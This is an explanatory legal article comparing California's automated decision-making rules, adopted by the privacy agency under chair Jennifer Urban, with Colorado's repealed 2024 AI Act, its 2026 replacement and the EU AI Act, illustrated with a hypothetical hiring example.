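# California's automated decision rules under Jennifer Urban, compared with the Colorado AI Act and the EU AI Act

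## How a California privacy agency came to regulate automated decisions

California, Colorado and the European Union each have rules for computer systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care, but the rules come from different branches of law. California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (the Agency), wrote that state's rules. The Agency enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and has used the public name CalPrivacy since November 2025. Colorado has put its rules into consumer protection law twice, because it repealed its 2024 Act in May 2026, before the Act took effect. The EU AI Act is a product safety law, under which AI systems must meet certain requirements before they go on the market.

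The laws share more vocabulary than legal theory. A developer builds or supplies the system (the EU term is "provider"), and a deployer uses it to make decisions about people. A notice is the information those people receive about the system and its use. In an appeal, a human with the power to overturn the decision reviews it. An assessment is a written study, required beforehand, of the harm a system might do and its intended benefits. California's rules and Colorado's 2026 Act also share the term automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, but define it differently.

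A hypothetical employer with $40 million in yearly revenue is hiring in California, Colorado and Germany. It runs 1,000 applicants through a scoring tool bought from a vendor. It rejects the 700 who score below 60, including applicant A, without anyone reading their files. A recruiter who can see the scores reads the other 300 files and rejects 280 applicants, including applicant B, leaving 20.

### Urban and the right to contest a decision

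Jennifer Urban has chaired the Agency's five-member board from the start. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Urban in March 2021 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *About CalPrivacy*), and Urban was still chair at the board's meeting on 1 May 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026, meeting transcript). Urban is also a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, and already had a view on automated decisions before becoming chair.

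Kaminski and Urban (2021) set out that view in *The Right to Contest AI*, published in the Columbia Law Review. Companies and governments were already using AI for university admissions, loans and the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, which raised concerns about discrimination, accuracy, fairness and accountability. American proposals mostly addressed those concerns for the system as a whole and before anyone used it, by testing it, auditing it and making someone accountable for it. Kaminski and Urban wanted individuals to have a right to challenge decisions as well. An audit can find a hiring tool accurate on average, but the tool will still be wrong about some people, and they may be the only ones who know the fact that exposes the mistake.

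The right to contest an automated decision is modeled on due process, the constitutional principle that an American government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. Due process does not bind private employers, so a right to contest a company's scoring tool requires a statute. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people contest certain decisions that a machine makes alone. Brazil's 2018 data protection law gives people a right to request a review, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes a right to contest in its recommendations on AI.

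Kaminski and Urban sort contestation procedures into four types, using two distinctions. The first is between rules and standards. A rule might give the applicant 30 days to object and the company 30 days to answer, while a standard would require a fair opportunity to be heard and leave the company to work out what that means. The second is between laws that guarantee only a procedure and laws that also give the person a substantive right, some ground on which the decision has to change. If the law guarantees only a procedure, the company can respond promptly to applicant A's objection and still lawfully reject A again.

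A rival view in the legal literature is that a human reviewer is the wrong remedy. On this view, if the problem with machine decisions is mostly bad prediction, people need a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine.

The Agency had to work from a statute about access and opting out, so California's rules do not simply turn the 2021 article into regulation. They include an appeal only as an option a business may offer in place of an opt-out.

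### What the voters asked for in 2020

That statute is Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which voters approved in November 2020. It amended the CCPA and created the Agency. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer turned privacy campaigner, wrote and sponsored it. He now sits on the Agency's board and became the sharpest critic of how the Agency used the law.

The amended CCPA requires the Agency to issue regulations on people's access and opt-out rights when businesses use ADMT, "including profiling", but does not define ADMT. Agency lawyer Kristen Anderson told the board at its meeting of 4 April 2025 that the Agency therefore had to write its own definition, and so had to decide how much of the economy the rules would cover (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

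At the same meeting, Mactaggart told the board that the campaign had taken the ADMT language directly from the GDPR, except for one word. The European provision covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the campaign left out "solely" because it looked like a huge loophole. By 2025, Mactaggart wished the campaign had kept the word.

### The broad drafts

The board first discussed an ADMT text on 8 December 2023, when staff presented a draft alongside companion rules on cybersecurity audits and on risk assessments, which are California's version of the assessment. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023), general counsel Philip Laird advised sending all three forward as a single package. As a result, later fights about the cost of the ADMT rules were usually about the cost of the whole package. Urban's early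 questions that day were practical ones about the audit rules, because the economists needed settled language before they could estimate the cost.

The draft definition of ADMT was very broad. It covered any system that processes personal information and uses computation to make or execute a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that ranks résumés for a manager. IAPP's *CPPA's draft automated decision-making rules unpacked* lists additional triggers that the draft proposed for board discussion: profiling people for behavioral advertising, profiling children under 16, and using people's information to train ADMT.

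In March 2024 the board voted 3–2 to advance the text, which only allowed staff to start the paperwork, according to Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step on New Automated Decision-Making Regulations* (2024). When the board considered formal rulemaking on 8 November 2024, Urban argued against further delay because the Agency had a duty to write the rules and had already been sued for being late, according to IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*. The board sent the package out for public comment, but some members signaled that they wanted looser rules. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions* reported this with some alarm.

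The proposal now had slightly narrower wording on human decisions, covering tools that replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. It still covered behavioral advertising, profiling at work, at school and in public places, and the training of automated tools. A business doing any of these would have to give people notice beforehand and a way to opt out. For advertising and profiling, but not training, it would also have to give them access to information about the system.

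The comment period ran until 19 February 2025 and drew 630 submissions totaling more than 1,600 pages. About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign supporting the draft. Industry groups and similar organizations sent about 165, and civil society organizations sent 13. Urban told the board not to put much weight on the count, because one of the 13 was submitted on behalf of 56 labor, consumer and civil liberties groups.

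### Was this a privacy agency's business?

Much of the opposition concerned the California Privacy Protection Agency's authority. At the November 2024 hearing, Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry self-regulatory body, said the advertising provisions went well beyond what the CCPA allows and compared them to asking a shopkeeper not to recommend things to customers (*Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session*, California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which also spoke at the hearing, thought the Agency was overreaching too. In April 2025, Governor Newsom wrote to the Agency urging it to keep to what Proposition 24 required.

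Mactaggart made the case at greatest length, at the meeting of 4 April. He said the Agency was "trying to regulate AI through the back door of privacy" when the legislature had dozens of AI bills in hand and the governor had a task force. He read out a list of six lawsuits he expected, including claims that the notices and risk assessments would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that the statute mentioned ADMT too briefly to support so much regulation. The Agency itself estimated that the package would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion and that the state would lose 98,000 jobs. Mactaggart moved to pause the work until staff had reported on the legal risk. Jeffrey Worthe, another member, asked how voters in 2020 could have meant to regulate AI when hardly anybody was talking about it, and was ready to remove ADMT from the package altogether.

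According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's April transcript, Urban answered that the board could not choose to drop the rules on automated decisionmaking technology, because the statute requires them. She said dropping them would also create a legal risk of its own. Agency lawyers added that the statutory phrase "including profiling" gave the Agency the power to adopt even the contested advertising and training provisions. Whether to use all of that power was a policy question for the board. Laird reminded members that they had already received confidential legal advice on these issues several times.

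Urban also disputed the claim that decisions about jobs and loans are not privacy issues. Urban argued that privacy law has long been about what others do to people with their personal information, including discrimination and civil rights violations, and that courts have said so. Urban mentioned gig workers who were dropped from a platform without notice and did not know what information the decision was based on.

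Mactaggart agreed with a surprising amount of this, but he was concerned with where information goes, "not the fact that it got processed". A mapping company, for example, has to know that you are driving to a clinic, but in his view it should not sell that fact to somebody else.

In the hiring example, nobody sells applicant A's file, so any complaint A has is about the decision. On Mactaggart's view, a privacy law has little to offer A. But that view is hard to reconcile with a statute that names automated decision-making and calls for a right to opt out of it. The drafting history also counts against it, because Mactaggart's own campaign saw the narrower European wording and chose not to use it. Urban had the stronger argument on whether the Agency could regulate automated decisions at all. How far it could go is less clear. The critics' case was strongest on businesses' advertising to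 their own customers, which Mactaggart said the 2020 measure had deliberately protected.

Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted strong rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sent a lawyer to the November hearing, supported them, as did Consumer Watchdog, which saw them as a way to let people see how decisions about jobs, college, loans and health care are made, something they cannot do now. Civil society organizations asked the Agency to widen the definition of ADMT to cover tools that merely assist a human.

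### Cutting it back

The board went through the draft with staff that day and cut a good deal from it, but never voted on a pause.

The term "artificial intelligence" was the easiest part of the draft rules to give up. Worthe wanted every use of it removed. Urban said people don't agree on what it means, and told the board about a computer science professor who considers a regression on a spreadsheet to be AI. Members also wanted to leave the legislature room to write a general AI law, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit*. As Urban said, the deletion did not change the structure of the rules much, since they depend on what a system is for rather than how it works.

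The removal of behavioral advertising from the rules was a bigger loss. Businesses large and small had objected to letting people opt out of ads from companies they already dealt with. Staff recommended dropping the provision, and all four members present agreed. Mactaggart admitted that he had once supported it by mistake, after confusing it with tracking across different companies' sites, which Californians can already refuse under the CCPA. Urban called the removal "a big deal" and insisted that the agency was deciding how far to regulate without conceding any limit on its authority.

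For the hiring example, the most important change is that the rules no longer cover tools that only "substantially facilitate" a human decision. Staff had offered the board a broader definition, a "solely automated" one, and one in between that borrowed from European guidance and Colorado's privacy regulations. The board chose the one in between. Under it, the ADMT rules do not apply to a decision process with enough human involvement. Urban argued against the "solely automated" definition by citing a news story about a health insurer. The law required a doctor to review each denied claim, but one doctor had processed 60,000 in a month by ticking a box for claims that software lined up by the dozen. Mactaggart agreed that the rules had to cover that case.

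The board also removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods or services" from the list of "significant decisions", California's term for the decisions that trigger the rules.

On 1 May, staff returned with a draft that narrowed the rules more than the board had asked. In April, members had wanted more examples of workplace and public profiling and a narrower trigger for training. Staff instead removed workplace profiling, public profiling and training from the ADMT rules, which now covered only significant decisions. Agency adviser Lisa Kim estimated that the package's direct first-year costs would fall by about 64%, and that at most 10% of the firms under the CCPA would have to follow the ADMT rules, compared with 25% to 100% in earlier scenarios. Urban interrupted to ask what the 10% was a share of, and later called the figure a surprise, neither good nor bad, according to the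 California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025).

Overall, Urban thought staff had made careful choices, but that the text had moved further toward business than the board's April guidance and the Agency had "really cut to the bone" of what the statute requires, IAPP reported. The law firm WSGR had the impression from the same meeting that Urban and the board were receptive to the narrower scope, unlike members of the public, who feared that employers would simply certify themselves out of the rules. The two accounts are compatible, since Urban could accept a draft she thought had reached the legal minimum while warning that nothing more could be cut.

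The board adopted the final package 5–0 on 24 July 2025, so Mactaggart voted for it too. California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, had approved it by 23 September, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a later update to *CA Privacy Agency Proposes Draft Regulations on ADMT* (Werner, 2023).

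## California's rules: what a business must do

The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) shows that Urban signed the final rules as chair. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to start giving people the notices, opt-outs and explanations that the rules require for ADMT, so applicant A cannot yet insist on any of them in early December 2026. Businesses must already assess the risks of new systems before using them.

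### Human involvement

In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), ADMT means any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For there to be human involvement, the reviewer must:

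- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output, together with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these requirements, the tool is ADMT. This includes cases where a manager has full authority to overrule the software but approves whatever it recommends without analyzing it. A junior recruiter who studies every file but is not allowed to depart from the software's ranking also fails, because the recruiter lacks the required authority.

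Spreadsheets, calculators and databases are outside the definition only if they do not replace human decision-making. Some commenters wanted an exemption for the software recruiters use to search a pool of applicants for keywords. The California Privacy Protection Agency refused in its replies to the last round of comments (*FSOR Appendix B*). A business that uses search software to make a significant decision without human involvement must follow the ADMT rules.

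Suppose that applicants A and B both live in California. The ADMT rules cover A's rejection because nobody read A's file. B's case is harder because the recruiter read B's file and presumably could have put B through. B's rejection is outside the rules if the recruiter knew what a score of 72 means, including what the tool measures and what it leaves out, and weighed the score against the rest of the file. If the recruiter glanced at the files and kept the 20 highest scores, the rules cover B's rejection too. If the recruiter ignored the scores, the rules do not apply, because the employer did not use the tool's output to reject B.

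### Which decisions and which businesses

The ADMT rules apply when a business uses ADMT to make a significant decision, which is a decision that provides or denies any of the following:

- financial or lending services, such as loans, bank accounts, money transfers and installment plans;
- housing, unless the system only checks that a place is vacant and that the person has paid;
- education, meaning admission, credentials such as diplomas, suspension and expulsion;
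- work, meaning hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination and pay, plus the assignment of tasks to employees;
- healthcare services.

Advertising never counts.

These rules apply only to businesses covered by the CCPA, which are for-profit companies that do business in California and meet at least one of three tests: they have more than $26.625 million in yearly revenue, they buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or they earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The employer in the example, with $40 million in revenue, easily meets the first test. A firm with $10 million in revenue could use the same scoring tool to reject A and probably owe A nothing under these rules.

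Government bodies and most nonprofits are outside the CCPA too. That excludes the University of California, public hospitals and most private nonprofit colleges, so the education category mainly concerns for-profit schools. The statute also exempts much of the data that other privacy laws govern, including patient records, credit reports and the customer data of financial institutions. A bank deciding on a loan works largely with exempt data, so it may owe the borrower little under the ADMT rules even though they cover lending. Insurers must follow the CCPA only for information that the state's Insurance Code does not govern, such as job applicants' files.

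For employment, however, privacy law is a fairly strong base. The CCPA protects any California resident, including job applicants, employees and contractors, whom most other states' privacy laws leave out. The ADMT rules will therefore probably matter most in employment. The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that 5,233 firms would have to comply.

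### The notice

A business must give people a "Pre-use Notice" before or when it collects the information it plans to process with the ADMT. If it already holds the information for another purpose, it must give the notice before the new use begins. It may include this notice in the privacy notice that the CCPA requires at collection, and one notice can cover several tools or decisions.

The notice must explain in plain language:

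- the specific purpose of the ADMT ("to make a significant decision" is too vague);
- the right to opt out, or the right to appeal if the business offers that instead, or the exception on which the business relies for refusing an opt-out;
- the right of access, and how to use it;
- the ban on retaliating against people who use their rights;
- how the ADMT works, including which categories of personal information affect its output and how the business uses that output;
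- how the business will decide about people who opt out.

The business can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its security or its defenses against fraud. If a person takes part in the decision but doesn't meet the test of human involvement, the business's explanation of how it uses the output may include a description of that person's role.

The employer cannot know in advance who will score below 60, so it has to notify every applicant. B will therefore also receive the notice, even if the recruiter's later decision falls outside the rules.

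A draft of the rules would also have required a notice after an adverse decision. The Agency dropped this requirement to reduce the number of notices businesses have to send, and reasoned that people would already have learned of their rights from the earlier notice. That seems optimistic, because the email rejecting A does not have to mention the scoring tool. A would have to remember a notice that appeared during the application process, perhaps weeks before.

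### Opting out, appealing, or neither

By default, people can opt out of a business's use of ADMT for a significant decision. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, including a link in the notice if it deals with people online. A cookie banner alone is not enough. The business may not require an account or the identity verification used for access requests. It must wait 12 months before asking someone who opted out to reconsider.

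Opting out mostly helps people who do it before the tool evaluates them. If A opts out before the scoring, the employer may not run A's file through the tool and must use the alternative process it described in the notice. If A opts out after the rejection, the employer has up to 15 business days to stop processing A's information with the tool and must tell the vendor to stop as well, but the rules don't require it to reconsider A.

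A business can offer a human appeal instead of the opt-out. The appeal comes after the decision, so it suits A better. The reviewer must meet much the same conditions as for human involvement and must also consider whatever A submits in support of the appeal. The business has 45 calendar days to respond and can extend that to 90 if it explains why. This is much less work for the employer than reading every file. If 5% of the 700 rejected applicants appealed, the reviewer would read 35 files.

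The rules don't specify any grounds on which the reviewer must reverse a decision. In the terms of Kaminski and Urban's 2021 article, A would have a procedure but no substantive right.

But the employer may not have to offer A an opt-out or an appeal. For hiring and admissions, a business is exempt from both if it uses the ADMT solely to assess how well the person would perform at work or in the educational program, and if the ADMT "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers pay and the assignment of work, but only if the business uses the ADMT solely for those purposes. A scoring tool that predicts job performance is the kind of tool the hiring exception describes. The employer would have to name the exception in its notice, and A would still have a right to an explanation.

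The conditions do restrict employers. The definition of performance at work leaves out union membership, interest in other jobs, where people go off duty, and most use of personal social media accounts, so an employer whose tool marked A down for posts about unions would lose the exception. So would one whose tool unlawfully discriminated. But an employer can claim the exception without having tested its tool, and A has no obvious way to show that the claim is wrong. Under the earlier draft, a business could use the exception only if it had evaluated the tool and put policies and training in place to ensure it worked and did not discriminate. The California Privacy Protection Agency replaced those steps with a requirement only that the tool work and not discriminate, which it called a flexible standard that would make the exception easier to use.

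No such exception exists for decisions about promotion, firing, loans, housing, healthcare, diplomas or expulsion. A business that uses ADMT for these decisions must offer either the opt-out or the appeal.

### The right to an explanation

After the decision, A can ask the employer to explain it. The employer must confirm that it received the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or within 90 if it gives A a reason for the delay. Before answering, it must verify that the request came from A.

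In its answer, the employer must explain the specific purpose for which it used the tool, the tool's logic, and the outcome, including how it used the output to reach that outcome. The explanation of the logic must let A understand how the tool processed A's information to produce an output about A. That explanation may include the score and the parameters behind it, and may say whether the score was the only factor. If the employer plans to use the same score later for another significant decision about A, it must explain that too.

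As with the notice, the employer may withhold trade secrets. A vendor is likely to consider the weights in its scoring formula a trade secret, so A might learn that the tool used work history, skills and gaps in employment, but not that the gap was the deciding factor.

Still, the explanation can help A use the CCPA's older right to correct inaccurate information. If the tool relied on the wrong employment dates, A can ask the employer to fix them. The California Privacy Protection Agency gave this as one reason for requiring explanations. Correcting the dates does not reopen the rejection, but it might help A next time.

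### Risk assessments

The rules on risk assessments reach further than the ADMT rules. A business must complete an assessment before it does any of the following:

- sells or shares personal information;
- processes sensitive personal information, apart from some routine payroll and personnel uses;
- uses ADMT for a significant decision;
- uses automated processing to infer things such as ability, reliability or health from systematic observation of applicants, students or workers;
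- makes similar inferences about people from their presence in a sensitive location such as a clinic, food pantry or place of worship;
- processes personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar technology.

The board removed the workplace profiling and training provisions from the ADMT rules, but narrower versions ended up in the risk assessment rules. An employer that continuously watches its warehouse workers and uses software to infer their reliability needs an assessment even if managers make every decision themselves.

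The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, to itself and to the public. It must write a report that states its purpose, the categories of information, how long it will keep them, roughly how many people are involved and who else receives the data. The report must also record the planned safeguards, who supplied information for the assessment, who approved it, and whether the business will go ahead. For ADMT, the report must also describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how the business will use the output.

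The business must identify the harms and benefits, but its report does not have to include them. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped the duty to document them to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase that recurs throughout its statement of reasons. An official who asks for the report may therefore see the safeguards and the conclusion, but not how the business weighed the harms against the benefits.

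The rules state that the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing if its risks outweigh its benefits, but they don't explicitly require the business to stop. To block the processing, the Agency would probably have to rely on another part of the regulations, which requires any use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, taking into account possible harm to people.

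A business must review each assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a change that creates new harms, makes known ones worse or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. It must keep each assessment for five years or as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer. Each year it must send the Agency a count of the assessments, the types of data involved, and an executive's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business did them. It has to submit the full reports only if the Agency or the state's Attorney General demands them, which either can do at any time, and it then has 30 days to hand them over.

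### What the vendor owes

If the vendor of the scoring tool meets the CCPA's definition of a business, it has two duties. Before it processes personal information to train a tool for significant decisions, it must complete a risk assessment. When it makes such a tool available to the employer, it must provide all the facts it has that the employer needs for its own risk assessment. This second duty applies only to ADMT that the vendor trained on personal information.

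The Agency limited this disclosure duty to facts "available to the business" and deleted a further one from the draft. The rules do not require a vendor to test its tool for racial bias, and a vendor that never did so has no results to pass on.

The same is true of the employer, since the rules contain no separate duty to prevent discrimination. They mention discrimination as an example of a harm to consider in an assessment, as something safeguards might address, and in a condition of the exceptions for hiring, admissions, work assignment and pay. The California Privacy Protection Agency responded to critics that existing laws prohibit discrimination whether or not a business uses ADMT for it. California's Civil Rights Council has also adopted regulations on automated systems in employment. Those regulations protect B as well as A, because a discrimination claim does not depend on whether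 the recruiter's review counts as human involvement. But a claim requires evidence, and there may be little of it because the rules impose no duty to test for discrimination.

### Dates and penalties

The main dates are:

- 1 January 2026: a business must complete a risk assessment before it starts any new processing on the list;
- 1 January 2027: businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must provide notices, opt-outs or appeals, and explanations;
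- 31 December 2027: deadline for assessing processing that began before 2026 and is still going on;
- 1 April 2028: first submissions to the Agency, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027.

As of June 2026, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance* page listed the rulemaking as complete and showed no later amendments.

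The Agency and the Attorney General enforce the rules. A cannot sue the employer for breaking them, because the CCPA allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. A can file a sworn complaint with the Agency, which must tell A what it decided to do and why. The Agency can also investigate on its own initiative and audit a business without warning. When deciding whether to pursue a case, it may consider how recently the rule took effect and whether the business tried in good faith to comply. The maximum penalty is $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves children under 16. If the employer failed to notify the 700 people it rejected automatically, and the Agency counted each as one violation, the maximum would be about $1.9 million.

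### Can a business certify itself out?

The Agency said it limited ADMT to decisions without human involvement mainly because using the technology this way carries higher risk, a narrower rule is simpler to follow, and other jurisdictions take a similar approach. It did not rule out widening the definition later. Changes across the whole package cut the Agency's estimate of businesses' direct costs over ten years from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The ADMT rules account for only 9% of the remaining cost, compared with 71% for the cybersecurity audits.

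Critics thought the definition made the rules too easy to avoid. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* called the package "gutted", but said it still protected Californians better than most states protect their residents. Commenters warned the Agency that people tend to defer to software, and that a business could add a token reviewer and declare itself outside the rules. They said companies had already used this strategy to avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins tells employers that sufficient human involvement lets them avoid the "burdensome compliance activities", but adds that the reviewers need training and must do an actual review.

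The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because using ADMT without following the rules violates the CCPA whatever the business calls it. Some critics asked for wording that gave reviewers "sufficient authority, resources, and time", but the Agency considered this unnecessary because analyzing an output already includes taking the time needed to do so.

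This is right as a matter of law, and it rules out the worst cases. The insurance doctor whom Urban described to the board, with 60,000 claims in a month, would have had less than ten seconds for each in a normal working month, too little time to analyze them. At five minutes a file, a recruiter would need about 58 hours to read the 700 applications that the tool rejected, and those applicants would get much of what an appeal would have given them. An employer might settle for 30 seconds each, and the Agency will have to decide case by case whether that is enough. Even a recruiter who takes five minutes may go along with the score nearly every time. The test covers what the reviewer knows, does and may decide, but not how much the score influences the result, which is closer to Colorado's test.

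The larger problem is that violations can be hard to detect. A business that concludes it has enough human involvement does not have to send the notice, report its conclusion or record its reasons. In the example, all 1,000 applicants learn about the tool because the employer openly lets it make the first cut. If the employer instead had a recruiter skim every file and decided that the rules did not apply, neither A nor B would know there was anything to complain about.

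## Colorado's 2024 Act and the law that replaced it

Colorado's 2024 Act included a duty to protect people from discrimination by automated systems, which California's rules lack. Colorado passed the Act in May 2024, postponed it in 2025 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, the 2026 Act, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The new law keeps much of what the 2024 Act would have given people after a decision went against them, but drops most of the steps companies would have had to take to prevent bad decisions.

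### What the 2024 Act would have required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, work, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome.

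Human review did not take a system outside this definition. Suppose applicants A and B from the hiring example live in Colorado. The Act would have covered A's rejection, which the tool made by itself. It would also have covered B's rejection if the tool's score was one basis for it, however carefully the recruiter read B's file.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. A company that met the Act's other requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

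A developer had to:

- give deployers documentation of the training data, the system's limitations, and how the developer had evaluated it for performance and discrimination;
- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination;
- warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination or probably had.

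A deployer had to:

- run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency;
- complete an impact assessment for each system, repeat it at least yearly, and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- check every year that its systems were not causing discrimination, and report any it found to the attorney general within 90 days;
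- publish a summary of its systems, their risks and the data it used.

The impact assessment had to include an analysis of discrimination risks and the steps taken to reduce them. In California, a business can leave the harms it identified out of its risk assessment report.

A and B would have received a notice before the decision. Afterward, the employer would have had to give them the principal reasons for it, explain how much the system contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. They could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if "technically feasible". Having a person read a job application is clearly feasible, so both could probably have insisted on human review.

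Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments and the public summary if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and passed on any comparable assessment the developer gave them. They still owed people reasonable care, a notice, reasons and an appeal.

### Why it fell

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to Forman, Glasser and Shah in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026).

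By then the federal government also opposed the Act. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order criticizing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over the 2024 Act. The repeal became law on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

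The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but the governor had wanted changes for two years. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. It is unclear how much the court has left to decide, since the Act that xAI challenged has been replaced.

### What the 2026 Act covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of AI systems. The bill defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. This definition can include a simple points formula, whereas the 2024 Act covered only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It excludes calculators, databases, spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine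 learning, and tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reviewer.

The Act's duties apply when ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means its output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than negligible) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by narrowing the options.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much lower than California's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* also called Colorado's definitions broader than those in California's rules and the GDPR. Both are right about the statute, which can cover a tool even if a human makes the final decision.

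The covered domains are education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial and lending services, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Legal services are no longer covered. The law firm Davis Polk found that the changes both widen and narrow the law's scope, because a decision now only has to "relate to" one of these domains, but there are new exemptions.

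Some of those exemptions are large. The Act does not cover advertising, search, content moderation or fraud prevention. It mostly exempts healthcare providers and health plans covered by federal health privacy law, except as employers, and it treats insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms as compliant. The employment category covers only actual or possible employer-employee relationships, so it may leave out the kind of gig workers Urban mentioned to the California board.

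### What companies owe, and what they no longer owe

Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and provide instructions for using, monitoring and reviewing it. They no longer have to explain how they evaluated it for discrimination. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether the rules should require developers to disclose their test results or state that they did no testing. Such a rule would give employers information that California's rules don't guarantee them.

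Before using the tool, the employer must give applicants a clear notice that it uses ADMT and tell them how to learn more. A prominent link near the application form is enough. Applicants have no right to opt out.

Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the employer must send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer must also explain the applicant's rights and how to find out the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The applicant would not have to ask for this information, as they would in California.

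The person affected by the decision can then ask for factual errors to be corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the power to override the decision, and understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the tool's output.

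However, the employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it can argue that a review is possible but too expensive. To refuse a review under the 2024 Act, it would have had to show that human review was technically infeasible or that an appeal was against the applicant's interests.

The 2026 Act dropped the 2024 Act's requirements for reasonable care, a risk management program, impact assessments, yearly checks for discrimination, reports of discrimination to the attorney general, and public summaries. It also removed the small-deployer exemption, so its remaining duties apply to a firm with ten employees as well as to a large one. Colorado dropped the general duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but a separate 2026 law puts a similar duty on chatbot operators. For at least three years after each decision, deployers must keep records showing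 that they complied, but they don't have to study a tool before using it.

### Discrimination claims and enforcement

Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and the 2026 Act determines how developers and deployers share liability. Suppose a plaintiff wins $100,000 in a discrimination suit and the court finds the employer (the deployer) 70% at fault and the vendor (the developer) 30%. The employer would generally owe $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. The vendor is liable only to the extent that the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, marketed or configured it to be used.

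The vendor can't use its contract to pass its $30,000 on to the employer, because the Act voids clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Such a clause can protect the vendor only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor didn't intend and the vendor had supplied the required documentation. Either company can still buy insurance. Vendors thus have some financial reason to test their tools, even though the Act doesn't require it.

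Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties, so A cannot sue over a missing notice. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before facing an enforcement action. The attorney general can skip this 60-day period for knowing or repeated violations, and the requirement to offer it expires on 1 January 2030.

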